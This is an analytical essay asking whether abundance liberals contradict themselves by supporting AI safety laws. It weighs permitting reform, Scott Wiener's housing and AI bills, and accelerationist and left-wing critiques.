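# Are abundance liberals inconsistent when they support AI safety rules?

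## What abundance liberals believe, and what a charge of inconsistency must show

Abundance liberals, who belong to the American center-left, hold that excess procedure keeps government and markets from building what people need, above all housing, clean energy and transport. The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought this view to a wide public with their book *Abundance*, published in March 2025. Some abundance liberals also want the law to impose safety duties on companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Critics on two sides call this inconsistent. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, say that safety review for AI repeats the mistake abundance liberals found in housing. Left and antimonopoly critics say that abundance liberals lift rules for the industries they favor, including AI, and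 keep them for everyone else. Whether either side is right depends on what abundance liberals believe and what kind of inconsistency the critic means.

### How a procedure becomes a veto

The book's thesis is simple: "we need to build and invent more of what we need" (quoted from its introduction in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Abundant Blindspot*). Its explanation of why Americans don't build and invent more is the interesting part.

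Housing is the original case. Klein and Thompson write in *A new argument for a progressive future*, an extract from their book, that no American city had zoning in the 1800s, but by 1933 zoning covered 70% of the population. The early rules mostly kept factories away from homes, while later ones restricted home building. By 1970 Bergen County, New Jersey, allowed new apartments on only 131 acres. In 2022 the Austin area permitted 18 new homes per 1,000 residents, while the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas permitted 2.5.

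The YIMBY movement ("yes in my backyard") formed to legalize more housing, and much of the abundance agenda grew from it. *Abundance and the permanent problem* (Lindsey, 2025) traces the ideas to two short books on housing costs, Ryan Avent's *The Gated City* (2011) and Matthew Yglesias's *The Rent Is Too Damn High* (2012). Brink Lindsey works at the Niskanen Center, a think tank that supplied several of the arguments in *Abundance*, so his account is partly an insider's. The activists learned their politics separately from these writers. Brian Hanlon, a founder of the modern YIMBY movement, recalls in Mother Jones' *Scott Wiener Defeated California's NIMBYs. Can He Fix America's Housing Crisis?* (2025) that early YIMBYs fought for one project at a time, then turned to the state legislature when they saw that rich towns with plenty of jobs would never choose to build.

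Zoning rules forbid construction outright, while procedural rules block it less directly. Klein explains how in an interview, 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project, and California has its own version, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). Under both laws, approval depends on how thoroughly the agency has studied every effect that a court might count as environmental, not on whether the project is good for the environment. An opponent can therefore sue over a gap in the study. The suit causes delays that cost money, and the developer may give up before a judge rules. The opponent can stop the project without winning an argument about the environment, or even caring about it. One man sued under CEQA to keep the University of California from expanding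 its dormitories at Berkeley, arguing that more students meant more trash and noise.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls a system in which so many parties can block a decision that little gets done a "vetocracy". In *An Abundance Reading List*, he observes that the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) lets any of the state's 40 million residents sue over a project they dislike. Klein used the word in a Vox essay, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, to argue that American institutions have become "biased against action rather than toward it".

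Klein's favorite example is California's high-speed rail line. In 2008 voters set aside money for a line that was expected to cost about $33 billion and open around 2020. By 2025 the estimate for the whole line had reached $110 billion and no passenger had ridden it. Environmental clearance of the route began in 2012 and was still incomplete at the end of 2024. Klein attributes this to the accumulated delays from different opponents, each of whom had a way to slow the project. Some sincerely feared damage to the environment, some wanted a playground rebuilt in return for their consent, and some didn't want a train going past their storage business.

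Klein and Thompson also don't blame the people who wrote the rules. "The ideas and movements of the last few decades are not our villains," they write, in a passage that Lindsey quotes. The laws of the 1970s addressed real harms, and Klein, who grew up near Los Angeles when the smog could choke him, credits them with clearing the air. He complains that other interests then learned to use the procedures for their own purposes, and that liberals never fixed those procedures.

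### What the agenda leaves standing

Abundance liberals want both fewer vetoes and more state capacity, the ability of a government to carry out what it has decided to do. People who treat abundance as a synonym for deregulation tend to leave out state capacity. The Biden administration's infrastructure law committed $7.5 billion to a national network of 500,000 charging stations for electric cars, but Lindsey reports that two years later seven new stations were running. Klein blames failures like this on process that government had imposed on itself. He wants civil servants to have the authority to make decisions, as in much of Europe, where officials settle many disputes that Americans take to court. Fukuyama likewise thinks permitting reform is necessary but insufficient, since the state must also become better at its work. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2025), in *Don’t make abundance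 the moderate omnicause*, describes the goal as "a strong but limited government", with power in the hands of elected executives such as governors and mayors, whom libertarians don't usually want to strengthen.

The abundance agenda never opposed regulation as such. "Government can be either the problem or the solution, and it is often both," Klein and Thompson write, and they add that a market left alone cannot distinguish between riches from burning coal and wealth from better batteries. In the 99% Invisible interview, Klein said he wanted "not the absence of environmental laws" but laws under which someone decides fairly quickly whether a project does more good than harm to the environment. Good projects would then move faster and bad ones might get more study, so a solar array and a coal plant would no longer face much the same process.

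This suggests a rough standard, though Klein never states it as a formula. A rule is acceptable if it leads an accountable official to decide on the merits within a limited time, and if outsiders can't easily use it for unrelated ends. The Union of Concerned Scientists instead reads the book as arguing that in many situations government should simply get out of the way, but this reading fits the book's own words poorly. If that were the principle, it would immediately conflict with AI safety rules.

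However, the standard is loose about who gets a say, as Klein admits. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him which objection troubles him most. Klein answered that abundance liberals don't know what to do about voice. He thinks people whom a project will harm should be able to say so, but hearings on an affordable housing complex draw people who already live on the block and never those who would move in. Similarly, the people who know how to use federal comment periods are mostly lobbyists. Klein's answer is to strike a balance. It is hard to show that someone has contradicted a commitment to balance, so abundance liberals are hard to refute quickly, but their critics also have reason to suspect that they set the balance wherever it is convenient.

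### AI safety rules, and a legislator who backs both

Here, an AI safety rule means a legal duty on frontier AI developers meant to prevent severe harm. There are five main kinds, which differ considerably in how much they restrict a company's ability to release its product. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish its plans for keeping its models safe. An incident reporting rule requires it to tell the government about serious incidents, such as a cyberattack. An audit rule requires an outsider to check whether the developer does what it has promised. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill that would require such audits. A testing rule requires the developer or an independent body to examine a model for dangerous capabilities. Approval before release is the strictest kind, because the developer may not release a model until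 a public authority agrees.

Lawmakers have mostly favored the lighter kinds of safety rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licenses for powerful models, but finds that an emerging consensus has since settled on published safety frameworks. Licensing still has supporters. Saikat Chakrabarti, who ran for Congress in San Francisco in 2026, proposed a federal agency that would license companies to train models at all, according to the local news site Mission Local (2026). Any requirement for government approval again raises the question of capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that required assessments before release are binding only to the extent that government assessors have the staff and tools to keep up with each new model. Abundance liberals should find this problem familiar,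 since too few assessors would mean either approving every model or making developers wait.

Scott Wiener is the clearest case of someone who wants both faster building and AI safety rules. As a California state senator from San Francisco, he spent eight years trying to legalize apartment buildings near public transit over the objections of cities. His first attempt, SB 827, failed in 2018. The last, SB 79, passed the state Senate by a single vote in September 2025. Klein had Wiener on his podcast in 2023 and, Mother Jones reports, credits him with much of the shift in housing politics. Wiener also campaigns on the abundance label, with a page titled *Scott Wiener is the Original Abundance Leader*.

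Senator Scott Wiener became interested in AI later, through a different group of people. He told Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that people from AI labs and startups in his district had asked him to talk about safety, and that he ended up at a series of dinners and salons on the subject. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols and created liability for harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His second, SB 53, became law in 2025, the same year as SB 79. His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* lists SB 53's main duties as disclosure and incident reporting, with protection for whistleblowers. Neither bill required government approval before release. SB 53 also provided for more AI capacity by setting up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, which his campaign counts among his abundance projects.

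In November 2026, San Francisco elected Scott Wiener to the House seat that Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987 (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, says he wrote the country's first major state AI safety law. If abundance liberalism is incompatible with AI safety rules, Wiener's support for both is inconsistent.

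### Contradiction, double standard, bad motive

Abundance liberals cannot fairly dismiss charges of inconsistency, because their own movement is based on such a charge. They say progressives demand affordable homes and clean energy and then defend the rules that prevent both. But critics who call someone inconsistent may mean any of three things, and each needs different proof.

To show that someone is inconsistent, a critic has to name a principle that the person holds and uses to defend one policy, then show that the same principle, read in the same way, counts against another policy the person supports. Klein and Thompson bring this charge against parts of San Francisco where yard signs declare that no human being is illegal, while the surrounding communities organize against new homes that might let poorer and immigrant families stay. Klein and Thompson call such voters "symbolically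 liberal but operationally conservative". But the charge depends on a further premise, which the signs don't state, that new homes would keep those families in the city. A homeowner who sincerely believes that new apartments only bring in richer neighbors is not being inconsistent, even if that belief is wrong, as Klein and Thompson's account implies.

The AI version of the charge needs a similar premise, that a safety rule affects a model roughly as CEQA affects an apartment building. Even if the critic proves this, a person who found permitting reform and AI safety rules incompatible could abandon either one.

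Someone guilty of a double standard applies a principle to some cases and exempts others for no good reason. To prove the charge, a critic has to show that the cases are alike in every respect that the principle makes relevant. Klein supports building in dense cities because they help produce ideas and let poorer people move up. Big Sur, a famously beautiful stretch of the California coast, does neither, so he had a reason to exempt it when he told Cowen, "I'm a NIMBY for Big Sur" (a NIMBY, from "not in my backyard", opposes local building). He would also protect some beautiful districts inside cities, but with a very high bar and perhaps a fixed number of designations, so that preservation doesn't spread to a quarter or half of the city. He applies that bar to New York, where he lives, and complains in the Conversations with Tyler interview about how much of it is off limits to builders.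 He would be guilty of a double standard if he had opposed apartments in a busy neighborhood that met his own test for building. To prove the charge about AI, a critic has to find an industry with hazards like those of frontier AI that abundance liberals treat more gently, or more harshly, without being able to say why.

A charge of bad motive is about the person rather than the argument. Whoever makes it must show that the person's stated reason isn't the real one. The best evidence is a case where the stated reason and the suspected interest favor different actions and the person follows the interest. Klein makes this kind of charge against California's unions, which relentlessly defend CEQA. He says they threaten developers with lawsuits and delay unless the developers make concessions or unionize the project. If a union drops its environmental objection after the developer signs a labor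 agreement, and the building hasn't changed, the environment was never the real reason for the objection. Campaign money alone is weaker evidence. Real estate and tech donors gave heavily to Wiener early in his career, as Mother Jones notes, but donors back politicians who already agree with them as well as those they hope to influence.

Proving that someone has a bad motive shows little about whether the policy they support is good. Klein, who broadly favors unions, doesn't conclude that labor standards are bad; he would like labor law to secure them directly. Demsas (2026) writes in *The hypocrisy of abundance* that "charges of hypocrisy are more compelling than they should be." A man who cheats on his wife may still be right when he advises others not to. Her February 2026 column was about interest groups, not AI. Klein and Yglesias had criticized advocacy groups' influence on the Democratic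 Party, and progressives jeered when abundance supporters then founded groups of their own. Her reasoning also applies to AI when the complaint is about donors, friends or failures to live up to one's own standards, but it doesn't answer a charge of contradiction. If Wiener's case for SB 79 really did count against SB 53, at least one of the two laws would lack the support he claims for it, however sincere he was about both.

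## The accelerationist charge: AI safety review repeats the mistakes of permitting

Accelerationists argue that the case for a housing law like SB 79 counts against an AI law like SB 53. Abundance liberals have explained how well-meant procedures kept Americans from building homes and railways. By the same reasoning, accelerationists say, abundance liberals should be alarmed when legislators write new procedures for AI developers.

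### From procedure to paralysis

The fullest version comes from Kevin Frazier, in *From Paralysis to Progress*. Frazier is a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas law school, and he wrote the essay in 2025, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. He takes three observations about procedure from the abundance movement and applies them to AI. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

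1. Additional procedures rarely work as intended.
2. A procedure that does work as planned can still defeat its own aim.
3. Procedure adds time, uncertainty and legal cost, which put people off starting a project at all.
4. The AI laws that states are passing or considering add procedures of this kind.
5. So we should presume that these laws, taken together, will slow AI development to a crawl.

Frazier gives two reasons for the first premise. The people with the most at stake and the most time dominate a procedure, and his example, like Klein's, is the housing hearing. Governments also take on more than they can run, and he cites California's trouble getting its consumer privacy agency fully working. He bases the second premise on NEPA, whose environmental impact statements take three years on average for certain projects and use up money and expertise that could have gone into building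 the green infrastructure they describe. For the third, he again uses housing, where developers who face a byzantine approval process in one place build in another.

The fourth premise applies the argument to AI. Frazier cites the audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, the reporting duties in Colorado's AI law, and a Vermont proposal for a new AI oversight body. He grants that each might look innocuous alone, but he worries about their cumulative weight, which he calls "procedure-induced paralysis", and wants lawmakers to adopt a "strong presumption" that it will occur. He argues that small startups and developers of public-interest tools would suffer first, and would drop projects, move to friendlier states or sell themselves to larger companies that can afford to comply. He therefore calls AI the "inaugural, high-stakes test" of abundance.

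Abundance liberals' own account of permitting strengthens this argument, because in it other interests took over well-meant laws. An abundance liberal can't defend SB 53 merely by saying that it is light and well meant, because Congress could have said the same of NEPA. This version of the charge applies even if AI safety rules don't resemble building permits today, as long as they are the kind of rule that grows into one.

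Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favorite precedent, and a better one than housing, because the fear that held it back was about the technology itself. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) blames the precautionary principle, roughly that a new technology must be proven safe before anyone may use it. He says the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He also argues that if AI would prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, slowing it down lets those people die. Abundance liberals want clean energy and should take this argument seriously. But Andreessen asserts his history of nuclear power without arguing for it, and he never weighs the deaths AI might cause against those it might prevent.

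### The comparison with NEPA

Frazier uses NEPA as one example among several, but an undated newsletter essay, From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3*, bases its whole case on the comparison. Like Klein, the essay criticizes NEPA for rewarding thorough paperwork, but it objects mainly to inconsistency. Each federal agency has its own NEPA procedures, exemptions and staff, so a wind turbine developer may face several versions of the same law. The essay finds the same pattern in President Biden's executive order on AI, which assigned work to many agencies, and in the AI audit laws of New York City, Colorado and the European Union.

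Duplication is especially harmful in AI, according to the essay, because many companies contribute to each product. One supplies the chips, another supplies the data, a third trains the base model, and a fourth adapts it for a particular use. If regulators intervene at every stage, small companies pay compliance costs several times over and the regulators exhaust their resources.

The proposed remedy is milder than the comparison to permitting suggests. From the New World asks lawmakers to intervene only at fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a general model, just before the product reaches users. Most of the research is complete by then, and the potential for harm rises. A single office that tested each model once, shortly before release, would satisfy this objection to overlapping rules, even, in principle, if the office could refuse approval. Supporters of AI safety rules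 might reply that such a late check misses whatever goes wrong inside the company beforehand, but that is a disagreement about the stage at which a rule should apply.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Scott Wiener, an abundance liberal, faced this argument in 2024 when he was trying to pass SB 1047. As Sharon Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, the bill then covered only companies that spent more than $100 million and used a very high level of computing power to train a model. It required them to submit to yearly audits, certify their compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury, and test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".

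The industry noticed the bill only after the state Senate had passed it 32 to 1. Andreessen's firm, a16z, warned that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. The startup incubator Y Combinator also attacked it. Andrew Ng, who used to run the Google Brain research group, told Goldman that sensible proposals for AI regulation exist but that this wasn't one of them. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, objected that a small unelected board would set vague standards and could move the thresholds overnight. His objection is the closest to an abundance argument, because it concerns what a rule can become. Wiener called the bill "light touch" and answered that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe happened after a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to reduce a catastrophic risk.

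Dean W. Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, made the most detailed attack on Wiener himself in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an essay for the technology publication Pirate Wires. His argument against the bill and his theory about why Wiener supported it don't depend on each other.

The argument is that SB 1047 would slowly kill open-source AI at the frontier. Anyone can download and alter an open-source model, so its developer can't control what strangers do with it. If the law holds the developer liable for their crimes, publishing the model becomes dangerous, and Ball expected the official guidelines to be impossible for open-source developers to follow. This objection is serious however good the motives behind the bill, but it has very little to do with abundance. Nobody holds a homebuilder responsible for what later tenants do, and the objection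 would stand even if American housing policy had been perfect.

Ball's theory about motive does involve housing. He traces SB 1047 to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, was also the first institution to fund the YIMBY movement. By Ball's count, it had given about $5 million to YIMBY efforts by late 2023. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021. Open Philanthropy had also given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047 and, in Ball's phrase, drafted it "in all but name". Ball writes that after such a long relationship, it isn't surprising that Wiener thinks about AI as the effective altruists do. As a second cause, he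 cites the California legislature's habit of seeing itself as the nation's technology regulator.

The money and the co-sponsorship show that effective altruists had access to Wiener and influence on the bill, but not that his stated reason was false. Ball himself asks why an ambitious politician would alienate the tech industry just when he hoped to represent San Francisco in Congress. One plausible answer is that Wiener believed in the bill. The Intercept (2026) also counts Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, among the donors who boosted Wiener's housing causes, and Tan publicly opposed SB 1047. Anyone who argues that housing allies determined Wiener's views on AI has to explain why he followed Open Philanthropy and not Tan.

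The shared funder also complicates the claim that the two causes conflict. Harvard's JOLT Digest lists Open Philanthropy among institutions skeptical of excess procedure, alongside the Niskanen Center and the Abundance Institute. Open Philanthropy understood the problem with permitting well enough to fund the early YIMBY movement, and it later funded AI safety work. It may have been inconsistent, or it may equally have thought that the cases differ; Ball's history doesn't show which.

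The theory about motive still spread. A later From the New World post reprinted long passages of Ball's account and proposed defining AI safety as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". Under that definition, nobody can support a safety rule out of concern for safety, so the post assumes the claim about motive that Ball had at least tried to prove.

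After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, some of its opponents held a party. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* quotes one guest as saying, "Thank god, AI is still legal." A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a Meta spokesperson called it a step toward the balance the company wanted. Semafor reports that the industry still largely opposed SB 53 as unnecessary, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the resistance as quieter than the year before and the bill as much weaker than SB 1047. Opposition fell as the burden did, which is what we would expect if opponents objected to the burden of a particular bill rather than to safety procedure as such.

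### Who accuses abundance liberals by name

The full charge, that a named abundance liberal betrays the movement by supporting AI safety rules, is hard to find in print. Ball accuses Wiener by name, but of siding with effective altruists and being an "avowed statist". He treats Wiener's housing work as the way effective altruists reached him, and never says it should have taught him to oppose the bill. Frazier names Klein as someone who popularized abundance and asks whether the movement will apply its ideas to AI, but he doesn't say that Klein has failed to do so.

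The Daily Economy's *‘Abundance’ of Contradiction* accuses Klein and Thompson of contradicting themselves by admitting that government is a tangle of competing interests and still wanting more of it. This is a libertarian objection to state capacity in general, and it would apply to a high-speed railway as much as to an AI regulator. Other supporters of faster AI development simply welcomed the book. City Journal's reviewer called it "great news" for a cross-party movement without which there would be no "Age of AI".

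Tan comes close to making this charge but stops short. In 2026 he joined Wiener to announce an antitrust bill, the BASED Act, which would stop the largest technology platforms from favoring their own products. In *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech*, Tan says that SB 1047 would have chilled AI development, but he compares the platforms, rather than Wiener, to NIMBY homeowners. He also defends his own consistency. "The logic is consistent," he writes, because overzealous regulators and giant companies can both shut out startups. That may be so, but the BASED Act would let consumers and businesses sue as well as the attorney general, which opens the courts to far more people than Wiener said SB 1047 would. Someone worried mainly about outsiders exploiting procedure would have found more to fear in the BASED Act than in SB 1047, so Tan's principle seems to be protecting founders.

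Several other opponents of AI rules supply the argument without accusing any abundance liberal.

- **Marc Andreessen.** Andreessen's manifesto lists "vetocracy" among its enemies, but it appeared in October 2023, well before Klein and Thompson's book, and it says that its enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. In a 2026 conversation, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), in *Beyond P(doom)*, discuss regulation as one of the institutional barriers to progress.
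- **The Abundance Institute.** Neil Chilson (2025), who works there, told Congress that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI. A submission to the federal government by the Abundance Institute (2025) complains of "hundreds of new hurdles" from state legislatures and, in the next sentence, of the red tape that delays infrastructure. The target is state lawmakers in general.
- **Chamber of Progress.** This technology industry group promotes housing and abundance itself. In its 2025 posts Chamber of Progress (2025) laments that Democrats are no longer the party of innovation, a complaint about the whole party.
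- **Think tanks.** Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, defends "permissionless innovation", under which inventors don't need prior approval, against what he calls the "mother, may I" approach. AEI's *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026) offers Klein and Thompson's readers a technology agenda along the same lines and accuses nobody of inconsistency over AI.

### Which premises need AI rules to resemble permits

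Some of the accelerationist argument applies to any kind of procedure. A company that has to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor spends money it could have used elsewhere, and some projects will be dropped as a result. A new AI office may also lack the staff to do its job. Abundance liberals have to accept both points, but neither shows that safety rules would paralyze AI development. The cost of an audit might ruin a three-person company but would hardly matter to one that spends $100 million on training a model, and SB 1047 covered only the larger kind. Opponents' fear for startups depended on indirect effects, such as large developers no longer releasing models for others to build on.

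The claim that insiders capture procedures depends on a closer resemblance between AI safety rules and permitting. Frazier's evidence is the zoning hearing, where neighbors turn up and object. That evidence applies to an AI law only if the law gives someone a similar chance to object, and a duty to publish a safety plan does not.

Frazier's point that procedures can defeat their own aim also changes when he applies it to AI. NEPA, an environmental law, defeats its aim when it obstructs clean energy. The equivalent would be a safety rule that made AI more dangerous, for instance by taking researchers away from safety work to fill in forms. That could happen, but Frazier argues instead that AI rules will deprive us of useful products. This may be true and important, but it is a trade-off between safety and something else, which one can accept without contradiction.

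Housing developers can leave a city with slow permitting and build in a faster one, and Frazier expects AI companies to move in the same way. Ball, however, complains that SB 1047 would have reached any company "doing business" in California, wherever it was based. If Ball is right, moving to Texas would not have helped an AI company that wanted to keep its Californian customers. One state would then have had a great deal of power over the whole industry. That is a fair concern, but it differs from the way slow permitting drives builders out of a city.

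Frazier's argument therefore rests mostly on the presumption against procedures, which he draws from cases that abundance writers chose because they went wrong. Yet *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (Frazier, 2025) praises Operation Warp Speed, the program that helped to produce Covid vaccines in seven months. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an outlet connected with the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047. Frazier writes that the government "reformed testing requirements", but it still tested the vaccines. The lesson he draws is to start from the goal and keep the procedures that serve it. That requires looking at each procedure in turn, which is hard to reconcile with a strong presumption against all of them.

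### What Frazier would accept

Frazier says he doesn't want a "laissez-faire free-for-all". He would accept regulation that sets clear, measurable safety outcomes and lets companies decide how to meet them, such as performance standards and risk-based assessments. He would also accept a federal baseline that might override conflicting state laws. In his AI Frontiers essay, he also asks government to build things, including public computing power for researchers. That abundance proposal has a counterpart in an AI safety law, SB 53, which includes a provision for CalCompute.

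These concessions bring him close to the people he is criticizing. An outcome standard works well when a regulator can measure the outcomes, as with pollution from a chimney. But a regulator needs to know whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons before an attack happens, so it has to rely on tests, and somebody has to check that the developer ran them properly. The outcome standard then becomes a testing rule, perhaps with an audit. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm" was in form closer to an outcome standard than to a checklist, and its opponents attacked it as vague.

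AEI's proposal to replace precautionary rules with liability for harms that actually occur has a similar problem. AEI presents it as common ground with abundance, but liability was one of the things Ball most disliked about SB 1047. Someone could hold both views, since Ball objected to making developers pay for other people's crimes, and that objection is compatible with holding a company liable for its own negligence. But much of the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, and a liability rule that exempts misuse would leave most of that danger for some other rule to address.

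Many accelerationists wouldn't go as far as Frazier. In *Failing the Future*, a 2026 essay urging them to moderate, Anton Leicht says their central demand has long been that government not intervene. His main example is the attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal law in their place. An abundance liberal can reply to accelerationists who hold that position that abundance never opposed regulation as such. That reply doesn't answer Frazier, who agrees with it. He and Wiener disagree about which rules to adopt and which level of government should set them.

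### Andreessen and the apartments in Atherton

Critics reply that some accelerationists favor building in general but oppose new homes near their own, and they cite Marc Andreessen. His 2020 essay "It's Time to Build" attacked NIMBYism, among other obstacles. In June 2022, he and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, signed an email to the town of Atherton, California, one of the richest places in the country, where they had a home. Jerusalem Demsas broke the story in The Atlantic. According to Fortune (2022), which also reviewed the email, the couple expressed their "IMMENSE objection" to new zones for multifamily housing and predicted that these would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". Virginia Postrel (2022) reports in *Marc Andreessen’s Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground* that the plan would have added 137 homes on nine lots.

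A longer extract in Vice is more damaging. The email says the town should consider any zoning change only after a "thoughtful General Plan amendment process" with "significant community outreach, participation and comment". This is a request for more procedure, made sixteen months before the manifesto that named vetocracy as an enemy.

There is some doubt about who wrote the email. Postrel, who calls the episode hypocrisy, thinks Arrillaga-Andreessen probably wrote it, since it uses "I" throughout and doesn't sound like her husband. Vice notes that it carried her email signature and that a city official confirmed it was authentic. Andreessen did not respond when reporters asked him about it.

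If Andreessen agreed with the email, he was applying a double standard to housing. Klein could give a reason for exempting Big Sur that followed from his reasons for building in cities. But Atherton is a suburb in the middle of Silicon Valley, close to some of the best jobs in the world, so the usual reasons for building apply especially strongly there. A writer at Econlib reserved judgment until Andreessen had given his side, but said it would not be enough to argue that America needs more housing and Atherton just isn't a good place for it, since any homeowner could say the same about their own town.

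None of this counts against what Andreessen says about AI, and one man's conduct doesn't show that accelerationists in general block housing. The email even gives some support to Frazier's first premise. A rich couple worried about the value of their house asked for more public consultation, and Fortune (2023) reports that by early 2023 the town had removed nearly all the multifamily zoning from its plan.

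## The left and antimonopoly charge: abundance lifts rules for favored industries

Left and antimonopoly critics complain that the abundance movement is helping the AI industry get its way, while accelerationists complain that abundance liberals want to slow AI down. One of the critics on the left is Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, who writes for the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. These critics see Marc Andreessen as part of the abundance movement. In *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, an early 2026 essay in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis points out that Andreessen's 2023 manifesto has a chapter on abundance and that one of Ezra Klein's early columns on the idea built on another Andreessen essay.

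In its strongest form, the critics' argument is that hearings, environmental reviews and public-interest lawsuits let people with little money resist rich companies. If lawmakers weaken those procedures across the board, the companies most ready to build will gain most, and at present those are AI companies. AI companies were already building data centers very quickly, so a movement that cared only about shortages would have had no reason to advocate for them, but abundance groups did. The critics infer that the movement chooses which rules to lift based on who would profit.

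This combines a charge of double standard with a charge of bad motive.

### AI among the core causes

The best documentary evidence is the "Abundance Landscape" report from Inclusive Abundance, a nonprofit that Gyauch-Lewis describes as the movement's main organizing arm. The report lists AI as one of five core policy areas. It leaves out transit, which abundance writers often discuss, though the group said it would add transit in 2026. Under energy, the group wrote that AI would need "a tremendous amount of energy" and that AI and energy experts must work together to supply it.

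Gyauch-Lewis finds the same priorities at the Abundance 2025 conference in Washington, where the schedule had about as much on AI as on housing. The featured speakers included Dean Ball, who had attacked Scott Wiener over SB 1047 and later wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, and a speaker from the chipmaker Nvidia. Two trade associations with big technology companies as members helped sponsor the conference.

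*Abundance* itself is weaker evidence. Gyauch-Lewis says that in the book's opening scene, set in 2050, widely shared wealth from AI makes the good future possible. In that scene, Klein and Thompson credit "artificial intelligence, labor rights, and economic reforms" together for less poverty and a shorter working week, though they add that AI's productivity lets people finish their work sooner. Klein has also said that he wanted to repair the relationship between progressives and technology. But someone can expect great things of AI and still want companies to test it, just as people who expect great things of a drug want trials.

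The "Abundance Landscape" report shows that a leading abundance group thought AI was central and wanted more power plants for it, which counts against the claim that the movement is only about housing. But the passage Gyauch-Lewis quotes concerns electricity, so it doesn't show that the group wanted weaker safety rules for AI models. The group has also changed its priorities, or at least how it presents them. According to Axios' *New group plots 2028 "Abundance" agenda* (2026), Inclusive Abundance planned policy papers on subjects such as housing, health care, energy, skilled immigration and family issues. Axios doesn't name AI among the subjects, though its list may be incomplete.

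### A convenient argument for AI companies

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) instead accuse AI companies of using abundance for their own ends. They wrote *Artificial Power* for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In their account, the largest companies have bet enormous sums on bigger models always being better. They need so many chips, so many data centers and so much electricity that even rich companies want the government to share the risk. Abundance gives them a respectable way to ask, because it holds that regulation makes energy too hard to build and that government should actively expand supply. The AI Now Institute therefore calls it "a very convenient tool for big AI to justify expanding its energy needs".

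The complaint about subsidies is harder for abundance liberals to answer than for libertarians, who can refuse to subsidize anyone. Abundance liberals admire public investment, so they need a way to tell which industries deserve it. The AI Now Institute cites the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program, as an investment whose purpose changed. It began as a counterweight to the concentration of resources in a few companies, but the Biden administration recast it in a 2024 national security memorandum as a project to keep America competitive. The purpose of CalCompute, the public computing cluster in Wiener's SB 53, could change in the same way.

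Brennan and her co-authors expected abundance liberals to worry about AI's energy use, because data centers use up renewable power and Klein and Thompson want fossil fuels to fall from 60 percent of the energy supply in 2022 to almost nothing. Instead, the AI Now Institute describes an "uneasy alliance" in which abundance "potentially converges" with a camp that cites AI as a reason to produce more fossil fuel. The hedging is appropriate, because the institute's evidence is an April 2025 House hearing at which legislators disparaged wind and solar power, and it doesn't name an abundance liberal who joined them. An abundance liberal who supported new gas plants for data centers while calling for fossil fuels to disappear would need to reconcile the two positions.

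### What the procedures protected

The procedures that abundance liberals dislike had a purpose, so it matters which industries benefit from their removal. Mike Konczal, an economic policy writer, explains that purpose in Democracy Journal, in a largely sympathetic review of *Abundance* and Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works*. He agrees that American government has become too slow and that the remedy is a better balance, but he thinks both books neglect the conservative movement. Liberals developed much of this procedure, he writes, in response to courts and conservatives who were hostile to public agencies. Presumably an agency that had documented every step was harder for an unfriendly judge to overrule. Other limits were meant to restrain officials such as Robert Moses, who remade New York in the mid-twentieth century with very little to check him.

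Konczal's history matters for AI rules as well as railways. The Supreme Court has recently made it harder for agencies to act. An abundance liberal would like a new AI safety office that decided quickly and kept thin records, but that office might lose in court the first time a company sued it.

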